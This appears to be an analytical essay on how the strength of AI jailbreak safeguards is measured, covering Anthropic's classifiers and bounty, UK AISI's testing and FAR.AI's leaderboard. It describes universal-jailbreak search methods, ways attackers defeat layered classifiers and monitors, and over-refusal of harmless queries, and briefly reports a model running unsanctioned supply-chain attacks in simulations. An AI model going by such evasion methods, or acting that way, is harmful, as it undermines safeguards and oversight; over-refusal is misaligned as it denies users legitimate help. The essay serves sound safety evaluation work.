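Outsiders can measure false positives on a public set of harmless questions, but only Anthropic can measure them on its real traffic. The result also depends on which classifier is tested and what it is compared with. In early 2025, an improved version of the prototype classifier that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. An improved version with the prototype's wider set of rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The Decoder reported the lower figure.

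An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad public test and 26% in a graduate-level test. A company could accurately report a very low refusal rate even if chemists found its product nearly useless.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 system in a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate could be lower. Anthropic presents the figure as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, measured from the 0.38% in 2025. But the drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% listed in the table for the last-generation design, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates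 than the final one.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed by switching off parts of the system. On a random tenth of the prompts from the 2025 bounty, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against an ordinary Claude model, so training the model to refuse did little against these attackers. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the reply classifier cut it to 0.5%. The rate was only 16% even without safety training, probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers no longer matched the marking scheme.

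A developer also knows what the classifiers were trained on. Sharma and colleagues built a test set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques left out of the training examples. The guarded system refused over 95% of these attempts, while Claude alone refused 14%. An outsider who saw the same refusals couldn't tell whether the classifiers generalised to new techniques or had been trained on similar attacks. But Anthropic wrote both the training examples and the test, so the test set reflects the attacks its staff knew about or could imagine.

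Anthropic can also see from the classifiers' scores how close each blocked attack came to getting through. In one analysis, it cut off each blocked reply where the classifier would have stopped it, and found that in 117 of 10,000 attempts the reply already contained harmful detail by that point. The papers report totals, such as one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but not the scores of individual attacks, so readers can't tell how many others came close.

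### Hours of testing and the UK result

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026), a query-only study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found universal jailbreaks against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search took about 660,000 automated queries and cost about $330. On biology questions not used in the search, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5% of the marking scheme, and to 68% when the researchers made some effort to draw out full answers. These averages exclude empty replies. Anthropic supplied the questions and confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

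The study attacked the classifiers in use on 27 November 2025, four days before Anthropic began its month of measurements on the probe-based system. It may well have attacked an earlier version. If so, its results don't contradict the claim that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak of the newest version.

It does weaken the confidence that hours of testing can provide. The single search used more than three times as many queries as the whole bounty on the final design. People working by hand would be unlikely to find such an attack however long they tried, so another thousand hours of their work would have added little assurance against it. The results are also consistent with a fair amount of risk from attackers like the bounty's participants. If every hour had the same chance of success, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours would be compatible, at the usual 95% level,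 with a rate of up to one per 580 hours.

The hours are better evidence about less skilled attackers, the group Anthropic mainly had in mind when it designed the classifiers. UK AISI's summary of the study, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack took months to develop and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. But a skilled group that finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

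### Reasons to discount the inside evidence, and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results. Its policy allowed it to release a more dangerous model if its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it said in 2025 that it hoped the classifiers would make such a release possible. That interest isn't evidence that the figures are wrong, and Anthropic also published several facts that weakened its case, including the winning entry in the public challenge, errors by its automated judge and the footnote about expert red-teamers.

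Anthropic's omissions are harder to judge. Its summary of the 2026 work mentions one universal jailbreak of the old classifiers but omits the footnote and the four later attacks that got the model to answer every question. Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions, but do not say what each of them found. The footnote doesn't give the number of experts, hours or attempts, so readers can't compare the experts' success rate with the bounty's.

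The refusal figures also lack denominators. The paper gives the 0.05% rate but not the number of queries it is based on. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over the request, by about 85%, but gives no rate before or after the change. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether the remaining fallbacks are a minor nuisance or a serious obstacle.

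Anthropic tells critics of the classifiers that a single bypass doesn't settle whether its models are safe. Sharma and colleagues recommended combining the classifiers with monitoring and quick repairs. During the public challenge, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged and gave participants automatic feedback on their answers. Anthropic says that in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the system if it found a weakness, while an attacker would have no easy way to check whether an answer was correct.

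The UK study supports much of this reply. The attack set off very many flags, and Davies and colleagues acknowledge that, under realistic conditions, many systems would ban the accounts responsible. They doubt that better checks on individual exchanges would be enough, so they recommend monitoring for patterns across many requests. UK AISI says Anthropic has since developed countermeasures against this attack.

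But most of those flags arise while someone is searching for a jailbreak. A person who later uses the finished jailbreak on a few questions would set off far fewer, and an attacker might spread the search over many accounts. The two papers measure the classifiers, not how well monitoring handles either case. Anthropic could test its reply by running a bounty in which it bans participants' accounts as it would ban customers'. It could then report how many participants finish and how long the others last before they are banned.

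## What further access gave the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has tested AI safeguards both with ordinary queries and with access that customers don't get. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntarily giving it unreleased safeguards, internal documents and versions of their models without the usual refusals. Its results are therefore some of the best evidence on whether testers with more access find things that customers can't.

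### Reasons to want more than queries

Casper and colleagues hold that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit, even of a system that customers can only query. One reason they give is that gradients make attacks stronger, and many query-only attacks are slower substitutes for using gradients. Some of these attacks estimate the gradient from many replies. Others start from an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, an approach Casper and colleagues credit with several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

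The advantage is smaller for language models than for image models. Gradients give less precise guidance for text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues accept that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive, and that some of the most effective attacks come from people writing prompts.

Testers with the weights can also change the model's activations directly. No customer could do that, but a model that still refuses when its activations are changed will probably refuse a wide range of prompts too. The evidence for this comes mainly from vision models, and Casper and colleagues describe the method as an active area of research.

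Safety training can leave a dangerous ability in place and only stop the model from showing it. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, can undo that safety training. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid it. A tester who does the same learns how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, but not how hard a jailbreak is to find.

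Interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a model's activations represent, can provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A tester limited to queries can only collect answers in which the model didn't do this, but one with access to the activations can check them for any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model probably has nothing to adapt to. These methods are still imperfect, and nobody has worked out how to apply the most thorough ones to large models.

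Documents help testers decide where to look. If a company shares its internal results, testers can spend their time on what it hasn't tested. If it shares its methods, they can look for shortcuts. They can also judge a repair better when they have the model from before and after it and the data the company used to make the repair.

### Reasons to start with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that every auditor should have at least query access. Their main reason is that a reply shows what the system does. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions, its developer can't deny that the system produced them, whereas an odd pattern in the activations or a careless decision in training may never affect a customer. They add that queries don't expose trade secrets, that the same test works on differently built systems, and that auditors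 can repeat it often.

Cen and Alur partly agree with Casper and colleagues. They accept that queries can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need other information. The main difference is that Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a large-scale procedure to every system.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it must produce the evidence. For refusals, the amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the presumption. A single verified jailbreak overturns the presumption that a model never gives a certain kind of help. If a regulator instead presumes that at least 1% of attempts succeed, the developer needs 299 independent attempts without a success to reject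 this at the usual 5% level, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Both tests need only queries, but a real attacker would choose the attempts most likely to work rather than a typical sample.

Query-only research is also useful when the concern is misuse, because people attacking a closed model can usually only query it. That argument fails once attackers have the weights, whether stolen or released by the developer. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people can then remove trained refusals cheaply and disable any separate monitors, and the developer can't repair the copies. The argument is also weaker when a company lets customers fine-tune its model, and it weakens further as open models catch up. Using other organisations' data, UK AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. After that delay, an attacker who can't jailbreak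 the closed model may be able to use an open one of similar ability.

Testers may need more than query access to keep up with attackers who have only queries. A test usually lasts days or weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale, and there may be many of them. With extra access, a small team may find sooner what many attackers would find eventually.

### What ordinary queries showed in 2024

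UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first technical results in May 2024. According to *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the Institute assessed five unnamed models already in public use and reported safeguard results for four. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that the safeguards of all five were ineffective, which goes further than the published results.

The testers used the standard requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and a private set of questions about capabilities that worried the Institute. They wrote the private questions so that people would seldom need the answers for a harmless purpose, which avoids much of the difficulty with Takemoto's questions about shares and bowel disease. They developed one attack for each model on a small group of questions and tested it on others. An automated judge based on StrongREJECT scored the replies,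 and human experts also graded some.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that all four models complied at least once in five tries with 90% to 100% of the questions. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reported compliance of 56% to 100% on the private questions with a single try. The extra tries could explain much of the difference, since five independent tries with a 56% chance each would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Without any attack, compliance was mostly low, but one model complied with 28% of the private questions.

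The Institute also checked whether the attacks made the answers worse. It asked harmless questions on similar subjects before and after applying each attack, and accuracy did not fall substantially. This is indirect evidence that the harmful answers were accurate too.

All of these attacks used the standard programming interface, so the Institute needed no special access to show that the safeguards were weak. Its advantages over most academic groups were its private questions and its subject experts. Inside access could hardly have raised the success rate, which was already close to 100%, but it might have helped explain it.

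### What expert hours measure

By the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced models over two years and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The Institute called a jailbreak universal if it worked across a range of malicious requests, and it says these attacks reliably got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Because every system failed, the Institute compared the strength of their safeguards by how long its experts took to find such an attack.

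The Institute needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, from another released six months later. Xander Davies (2025) gave further comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
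| Type of request, same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Company, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The difference between types of request helps explain why public evidence about jailbreaks seems contradictory. Davies observed that a model may look very robust in its developer's safety report, yet people may post toxic replies from it within days. The report and the posts can both be accurate, because companies have put most of their effort into defending against a narrow set of biological requests. The separate monitors that screen for those requests may not cover anything else.

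The 40-fold difference is harder to interpret than it looks because the testers did different tasks. They used a public attack on the older model but had to develop their own for the newer one. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public attack. If nobody had published it, breaking the older model might also have taken hours.

The ratio may also understate the improvement. Davies said his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved. The same experts might have needed more than seven hours on the newer model with the skills they had six months earlier.

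UK AISI gives only one time for each model, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from the tester or from luck. It also doesn't say what the testers could see in these two cases. In general, the Institute tests models through an API, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from those the public gets. Someone who can watch a classifier's scores should need fewer hours than a customer, so a time of seven hours means little unless we know what access the testers had.

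Expert hours also leave out work done by a computer, which did most of the search in the Institute's February 2026 study. They can't be compared with the 1,736 hours of Anthropic's bounty, which include everybody's failed attempts. Davies called time a rough metric and said his team was working on better ones. The increase from minutes to most of a working day is still good evidence that some safeguards improved a lot, since chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

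UK AISI does not name the models, because it wants to show trends rather than rank companies. Customers and officials therefore can't tell from the report which company's safeguards lasted 10 minutes.

### Capability and robustness

UK AISI found that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, although they might be expected to understand better what a request is for. The data came from a public competition that it ran with the firm Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. UK AISI compared the average success rate of selected attacks with each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and the effect of capability was much smaller than the differences in the table.

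Davies concluded that the improvement came mainly from companies' effort and investment, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training. The competition data support part of this conclusion, since they show that capability alone didn't make these models robust. The Institute also points out that more capable models can be easier to attack in one respect, because they may understand languages or encodings that a weaker monitor can't read. The competition data don't measure investment, so the evidence that investment helped comes from the Institute's experience of which systems were hard to attack. That evidence would be stronger if the Institute had published a measure of how much each company had done.

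The competition's participants, like other outsiders, could learn this from the models' replies without privileged access. Such access would help explain why one well-funded safeguard works better than another.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI opened up

Both companies described their work with the Institute in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers tests of its biological safeguards from May of that year, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of several versions of the classifiers described above.

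| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Early versions of the classifiers |
| Models without refusals | Variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse, details of safeguard design | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, safeguard reports, detailed content policy |
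| Signals from the safeguards | The written reasoning of the monitor models | Classifier scores during testing |
| Changes for testing | Some safeguards and account bans switched off, custom configurations | Several levels of protection |
| Weights, gradients or activations | None listed | None listed |

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but leaves the companies to report the findings.

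Most of this is what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. The scores and the monitor's reasoning are closer to grey-box access, which gives a limited view of a system's inner workings. The Institute also says it often can't fine-tune the models it tests. Its published work with the two companies is therefore a fair test of whether documents and internal signals help, but it provides almost no evidence on whether gradients or interpretability tools would have found more.

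Anthropic says models without refusals allowed testers to score harmful replies precisely and measure what the model could do. In 2024 the Institute had to use harmless questions to estimate the quality of jailbroken answers, but with an unprotected model it could compare the harmful answers directly, as Anthropic does in its own tests.

### Which findings depended on the access

The clearest benefit was that the Institute found weaknesses in prototypes, so the companies could repair them before any customer could exploit them. Even a skilled outsider can't test a safeguard that isn't public yet.

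UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its software, policy enforcement and classifier training. The reports included universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, which the Institute found partly by hand and partly with automated methods. OpenAI says that access to the monitor's reasoning made this work more efficient, and that some failures would have been much harder for attackers to find without such access. But it doesn't identify those failures, so readers can't tell what share of the reported failures they were.

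The structure of the safeguards suggests why seeing inside would help. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety report for that product, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower monitor model judges whether the reply is safe to show. In OpenAI's tests the model itself gave a safe answer to 87.9% of the challenging prompts that biology experts had written. The classifier recognised 96.0% of biology content, and the monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful content in a difficult test set. If these errors were independent, the share of the experts' prompts that would get an unsafe reply past every layer would be

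0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) = 0.024

or about 2.4%. The three figures come from different test sets, so this is only an illustration. An attacker would also look for inputs that defeat all the layers together, and for those the rate could be far higher. Someone with only queries sees the final result and has to guess which layer to work on. The Institute could read the monitor's reasoning and switch parts of the system off.

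Other findings probably needed much less access. UK AISI found faults in how OpenAI had configured its products that let harmful content pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI describes this testing of the complete product as especially beneficial. Because the faults were in the product that customers use, a skilled customer might well have found some of them before OpenAI closed the account.

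Anthropic lists five kinds of discovery, including universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking the attack. Tailoring an attack presumably takes some knowledge of the defence, and Anthropic says that its documents saved testers from searching blindly. But it doesn't link any discovery to a particular document, score or model version. It also reports the discoveries of UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI together, without saying which of them found what.

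The Institute's February 2026 study, however, found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers with queries alone, although the researchers may have drawn on what they learned from earlier work with more access. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand the product's design before it attacked the released version. The team found two new vulnerabilities and used them in an attack that succeeded about half the time. This attack took over a user's session and did not involve refusals, but knowledge from early access could help testers of refusals in the same way.

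Comparing UK AISI with other outside testers doesn't isolate the effect of access either. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that the research group FAR.AI found only three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 40 hours. UK AISI found more, but it also had several months, a different team and roughly weekly meetings with OpenAI's staff. A company could isolate the effect by giving two equally skilled teams the same targets and hours, and letting only one see the monitor's reasoning. Neither company has described such an experiment.

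Access also mattered less than the effort put into finding new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe answers to at least 99.5% of prompts in each of four categories when OpenAI added known jailbreaks. OpenAI had complete access to its model, but this test only reused old attacks, while UK AISI's experts were finding new ones against the biological safeguards in the same months. The two tests covered different requests, so the results don't conflict, but the high score was poor evidence about what a determined expert could do.

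### What the access could not show

With account bans switched off, the Institute's testers could keep working after triggering flags that might have got an attacker banned. This was sensible if the aim was to find as many weaknesses as possible, but it makes the findings weaker evidence of what an attacker would achieve.

OpenAI reports that the Institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many flags. OpenAI infers from this that it would probably detect a real attacker through its monitoring and eventually ban them. That is plausible, but the tests did not show it, because nobody was being banned. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags there were, how quickly its staff would have reacted, or whether an attacker could have avoided a ban by using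 many accounts.

Most of the red-team research that UK AISI has published in 2026 concerns what AI systems do without being asked. In July it described its tests of the monitors that AI companies use internally. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. These results matter for safety, but they don't measure how well a model refuses harmful requests.

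Further access may be most valuable when testers find nothing. The best example comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes through their own actions. METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025 and concluded that several such risks were unlikely. OpenAI reports that METR said background information from the company gave it much higher confidence than in its earlier pre-release tests. For example, METR had asked whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that might encourage it to hide its reasoning, and whether the company knew of internal results that contradicted METR's own. Querying the model could not have answered those questions. The same kind of information could strengthen a null result about jailbreaks, for instance if a developer disclosed every universal jailbreak that its own staff had found. But METR's added confidence depended partly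 on believing what OpenAI told it.

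## FAR.AI's comparison of four models in July 2026

On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a comparison of the leading models of four competing companies. Its staff sent the same jailbreaks to each model through the programming interfaces that customers use, so they needed no special access. They then ranked the models on a public AI Security Leaderboard by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

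### How FAR.AI built and scored the attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The team wrote its own versions because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The team fixed every attack in advance, so none adapted to a model's replies.

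The 360 harmful requests are split evenly among five domains, 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers have little innocent use, each reviewed by two outside experts. The other half openly state a harmful purpose.

Sending every attack with every request to four models would have taken more than two million exchanges, so the team screened the attacks. To count as a universal jailbreak in a domain, an attack had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. A small OpenAI model scored each reply on compliance, relevance, and how much of a marking scheme it covered, and the reply had to pass on all three.

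The test conditions were nearly the same for all four models, though FAR.AI describes them as identical. The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the other three models and with a lower limit on reply length. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, used less reasoning in the first screen. This probably put them at a disadvantage, since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

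### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Total | Headline cost to find one | Cost by domain for an attacker who stops at the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
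| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 in all five |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 in all five |

The totals count each attack once, even if it was universal in several domains. Many of the attacks share techniques, and one fix might stop a large number of them, so Grok 4.5's total of 448 doesn't mean it had 448 separate weaknesses.

FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none. The attacks therefore account for most of the harmful replies from Grok and Gemini.

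Biology is the exception to the split between two weak models and two strong ones. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four, and the expert's attacks found none on Grok 4.5. The judge's errors may be part of the reason. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks, rising to 33% in biology. If those misses were random, an attack that worked on every biology request would register on only about 67% of them, short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be entirely random, because attacks did reach 75% in explosives, where the judge missed 27%, but they may still have hidden some universal biology jailbreaks.

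The true miss rate could also be higher than 23.6%, because the team labelled roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies from the two weaker models in this check, while unflagged replies were probably far more common in the full test. The 200 replies the team labelled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate for well-defended models is unknown.

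### What the dollar figures measure

The headline cost appears to be the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each would mean FAR.AI spent about $3,700. This average is convenient for comparing models, but a real attacker may need only one jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues therefore made another estimate, shown in the last column of the table. They imagine an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops when one proves universal. Roughly,

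expected cost = price per try × tries per attack × attacks tried before one works

They raise the result if the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer chances than ten different ideas.

The two methods can rank the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In the other estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random attacks beat Grok, at $206, and chemical weapons are the cheapest, at $102. The announcement also claims $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, because an attack counted if it was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

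The cost of breaking a model depends on both its robustness and its price per query. If a company doubled that price, its model would appear twice as hard to break. Random attacks succeeded 3.5 times as often on Grok 4.5 as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the headline costs differ by a factor of 4.8 because FAR.AI also spent more on testing Gemini. The figures leave out the work of building the tools, the expert's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without FAR.AI's tools, the costs are useful only for comparing models.

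The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit for cases where the search found nothing. It is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't be used to tell which of the two strongest models is more robust. Timm and colleagues write that, with 95% confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least this much. But their formula gives an average cost, and a lucky attacker could succeed after spending much less.

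FAR.AI bases its claim of a more than hundredfold gap on a comparison of this limit with the $58 for Grok, which comes from the other method. If both figures are calculated for an attacker who stops at the first jailbreak, the gap is at least 139-fold for chemical requests to Grok and at least 24-fold for cyber requests to Gemini.

### What 1,000 failures can rule out

If a share p of all possible combinations would work against Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random draws would all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test rules out a higher share at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on p after N failures and no successes is roughly 3/N.

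A limit of 0.3% still allows up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations to work. The limit is weaker for any one kind of attack because the team spread its random draws evenly over 23 main strategies, or about 43 draws each. Up to about 7% of the combinations built on a given strategy could therefore work. The limit also covers only attacks that the judge would have classified as universal. The eight-request screen matters less because, if the judge made no mistakes, it would discard only about 3% of attacks that work on 75% of requests.

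That calculation requires a random sample, so it doesn't justify reporting a limit of 0.6% for the 500 attacks the expert chose from experience. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Someone who knew only the first figure would have badly underestimated what a skilled person could do.

The expert's failures against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are still probably better evidence of robustness than the failures of the random attacks, because the expert's attacks did much better than the random ones on the other two models. But the expert did not tailor the attacks to any model. An attacker who studied how Fable 5 refuses and adjusted each attempt might succeed, even though all 500 attacks failed.

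The limit doesn't apply to techniques outside the list, because the software could not have selected them. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's replies to improve the next attempt, because they cost too much to run at this scale. The UK AI Security Institute's adaptive search against Anthropic's earlier classifiers took eleven times as many queries as FAR.AI's first screen of each model.

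Cisco's tests of 15 earlier commercial models suggest that attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker adapts. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks on Claude models succeeded in the low single digits of percent with one message and 11% to 16% of the time when the attacker could adapt over a conversation. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%. These figures come from different requests and count individual successes, so they can't be converted into a number of universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also considers the two leading systems, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, breakable. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, a determined expert would need weeks to break them.

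The 75% threshold also excludes narrow jailbreaks, such as the one reported against Fable 5 in June. An attack that unlocked half of the cyber requests would not have counted.

### What the comparison adds, and what it leaves unexplained

FAR.AI tested all four companies' models with the same requests, attacks and judge, which removes most of the differences that make the academic success rates hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Anthropic can't report how Grok would have performed in its bug bounty, and a company that tests only its own models has little reason to publish an unfavourable comparison.

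The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. A report on biology alone would have shown a clear improvement without showing that it was limited to biology.

In a separate test, the security company F5 also placed Fable 5 at the top of its rankings and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, according to its *AI Insights August 2026* (2026). F5 sells security products, and its test may share some of FAR.AI's blind spots, but the matching results make it less likely that the ranking depends on FAR.AI's choice of requests.

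FAR.AI's data only hint at why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attacks. Fable 5's interface blocked all plain requests before the model replied. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked most plain biology and cyber requests but no more than 20% in any other domain, yet the model still resisted every attack in those other domains. Something later in the system must have stopped those attacks, perhaps the model's own training or a check on its replies. Gemini's interface blocked nearly all plain biology requests and almost nothing else, which suggests that Google knew how to build such a filter and had not extended it to the other domains.

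Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. That is plausible, but a comparison of four finished products can't separate the effect of the layers from the effects of better training or stricter thresholds. FAR.AI also didn't measure how often each system refuses harmless requests, so a system that blocked everything would have tied for first place. Fable 5's safety margin is wide. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Fable 5 had passed his question about how sake is fermented to a less capable model because it treated the question as biology.

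Outsiders also cannot tell whether the two models had been trained against these techniques. Most of the techniques were public, and Anthropic's training examples include imitations of known jailbreaks, so Fable 5's safeguards had probably been trained on similar attacks. If so, their success here is weaker evidence that they would stop new ones. FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could improve their safeguards. If FAR.AI reuses the same techniques, later scores will partly measure how well the companies prepared for them. It could check for this by keeping some techniques secret and comparing scores on those with scores on the disclosed ones.

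### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, companies should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered attack built from the 67 techniques reliably gets dangerous help in the five domains. FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, filtering requests and replies independently, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks.

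FAR.AI calls the standard a floor, meaning that a model could meet it and still be insecure. A model that fails it lacks protections that competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems or use it to decide which models need closer testing. A cheap test that reliably finds weak models would be useful for the second purpose even if it could not certify strong ones.

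Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

Shah's objection has some merit, because FAR.AI required detailed and relevant replies but did not check whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. A draft rating scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats that help as the most important consideration. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores cyber jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how widely they apply, and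 how easy they are to deploy and to find. FAR.AI's cost figure mainly covers how easy they are to find. Still, Google could dismiss 249 attacks that each worked on at least three quarters of a domain's requests only by showing that the replies were inaccurate or of little use.

Companies also disagree about which jailbreaks matter. Gleave said one developer dismissed a universal jailbreak as outside its plans, while another treated the same kind of output as a top priority. Some of the gap between models may therefore reflect which jailbreaks each company chose to defend against.

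### FAR.AI's ties to the companies and later tests

FAR.AI has worked with some of the companies it ranks, for example by testing ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's account of its own work, says it also told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful views. Newer versions did so much less often. This work gives FAR.AI useful experience, but it may also make the organisation reluctant to offend companies whose cooperation it wants.

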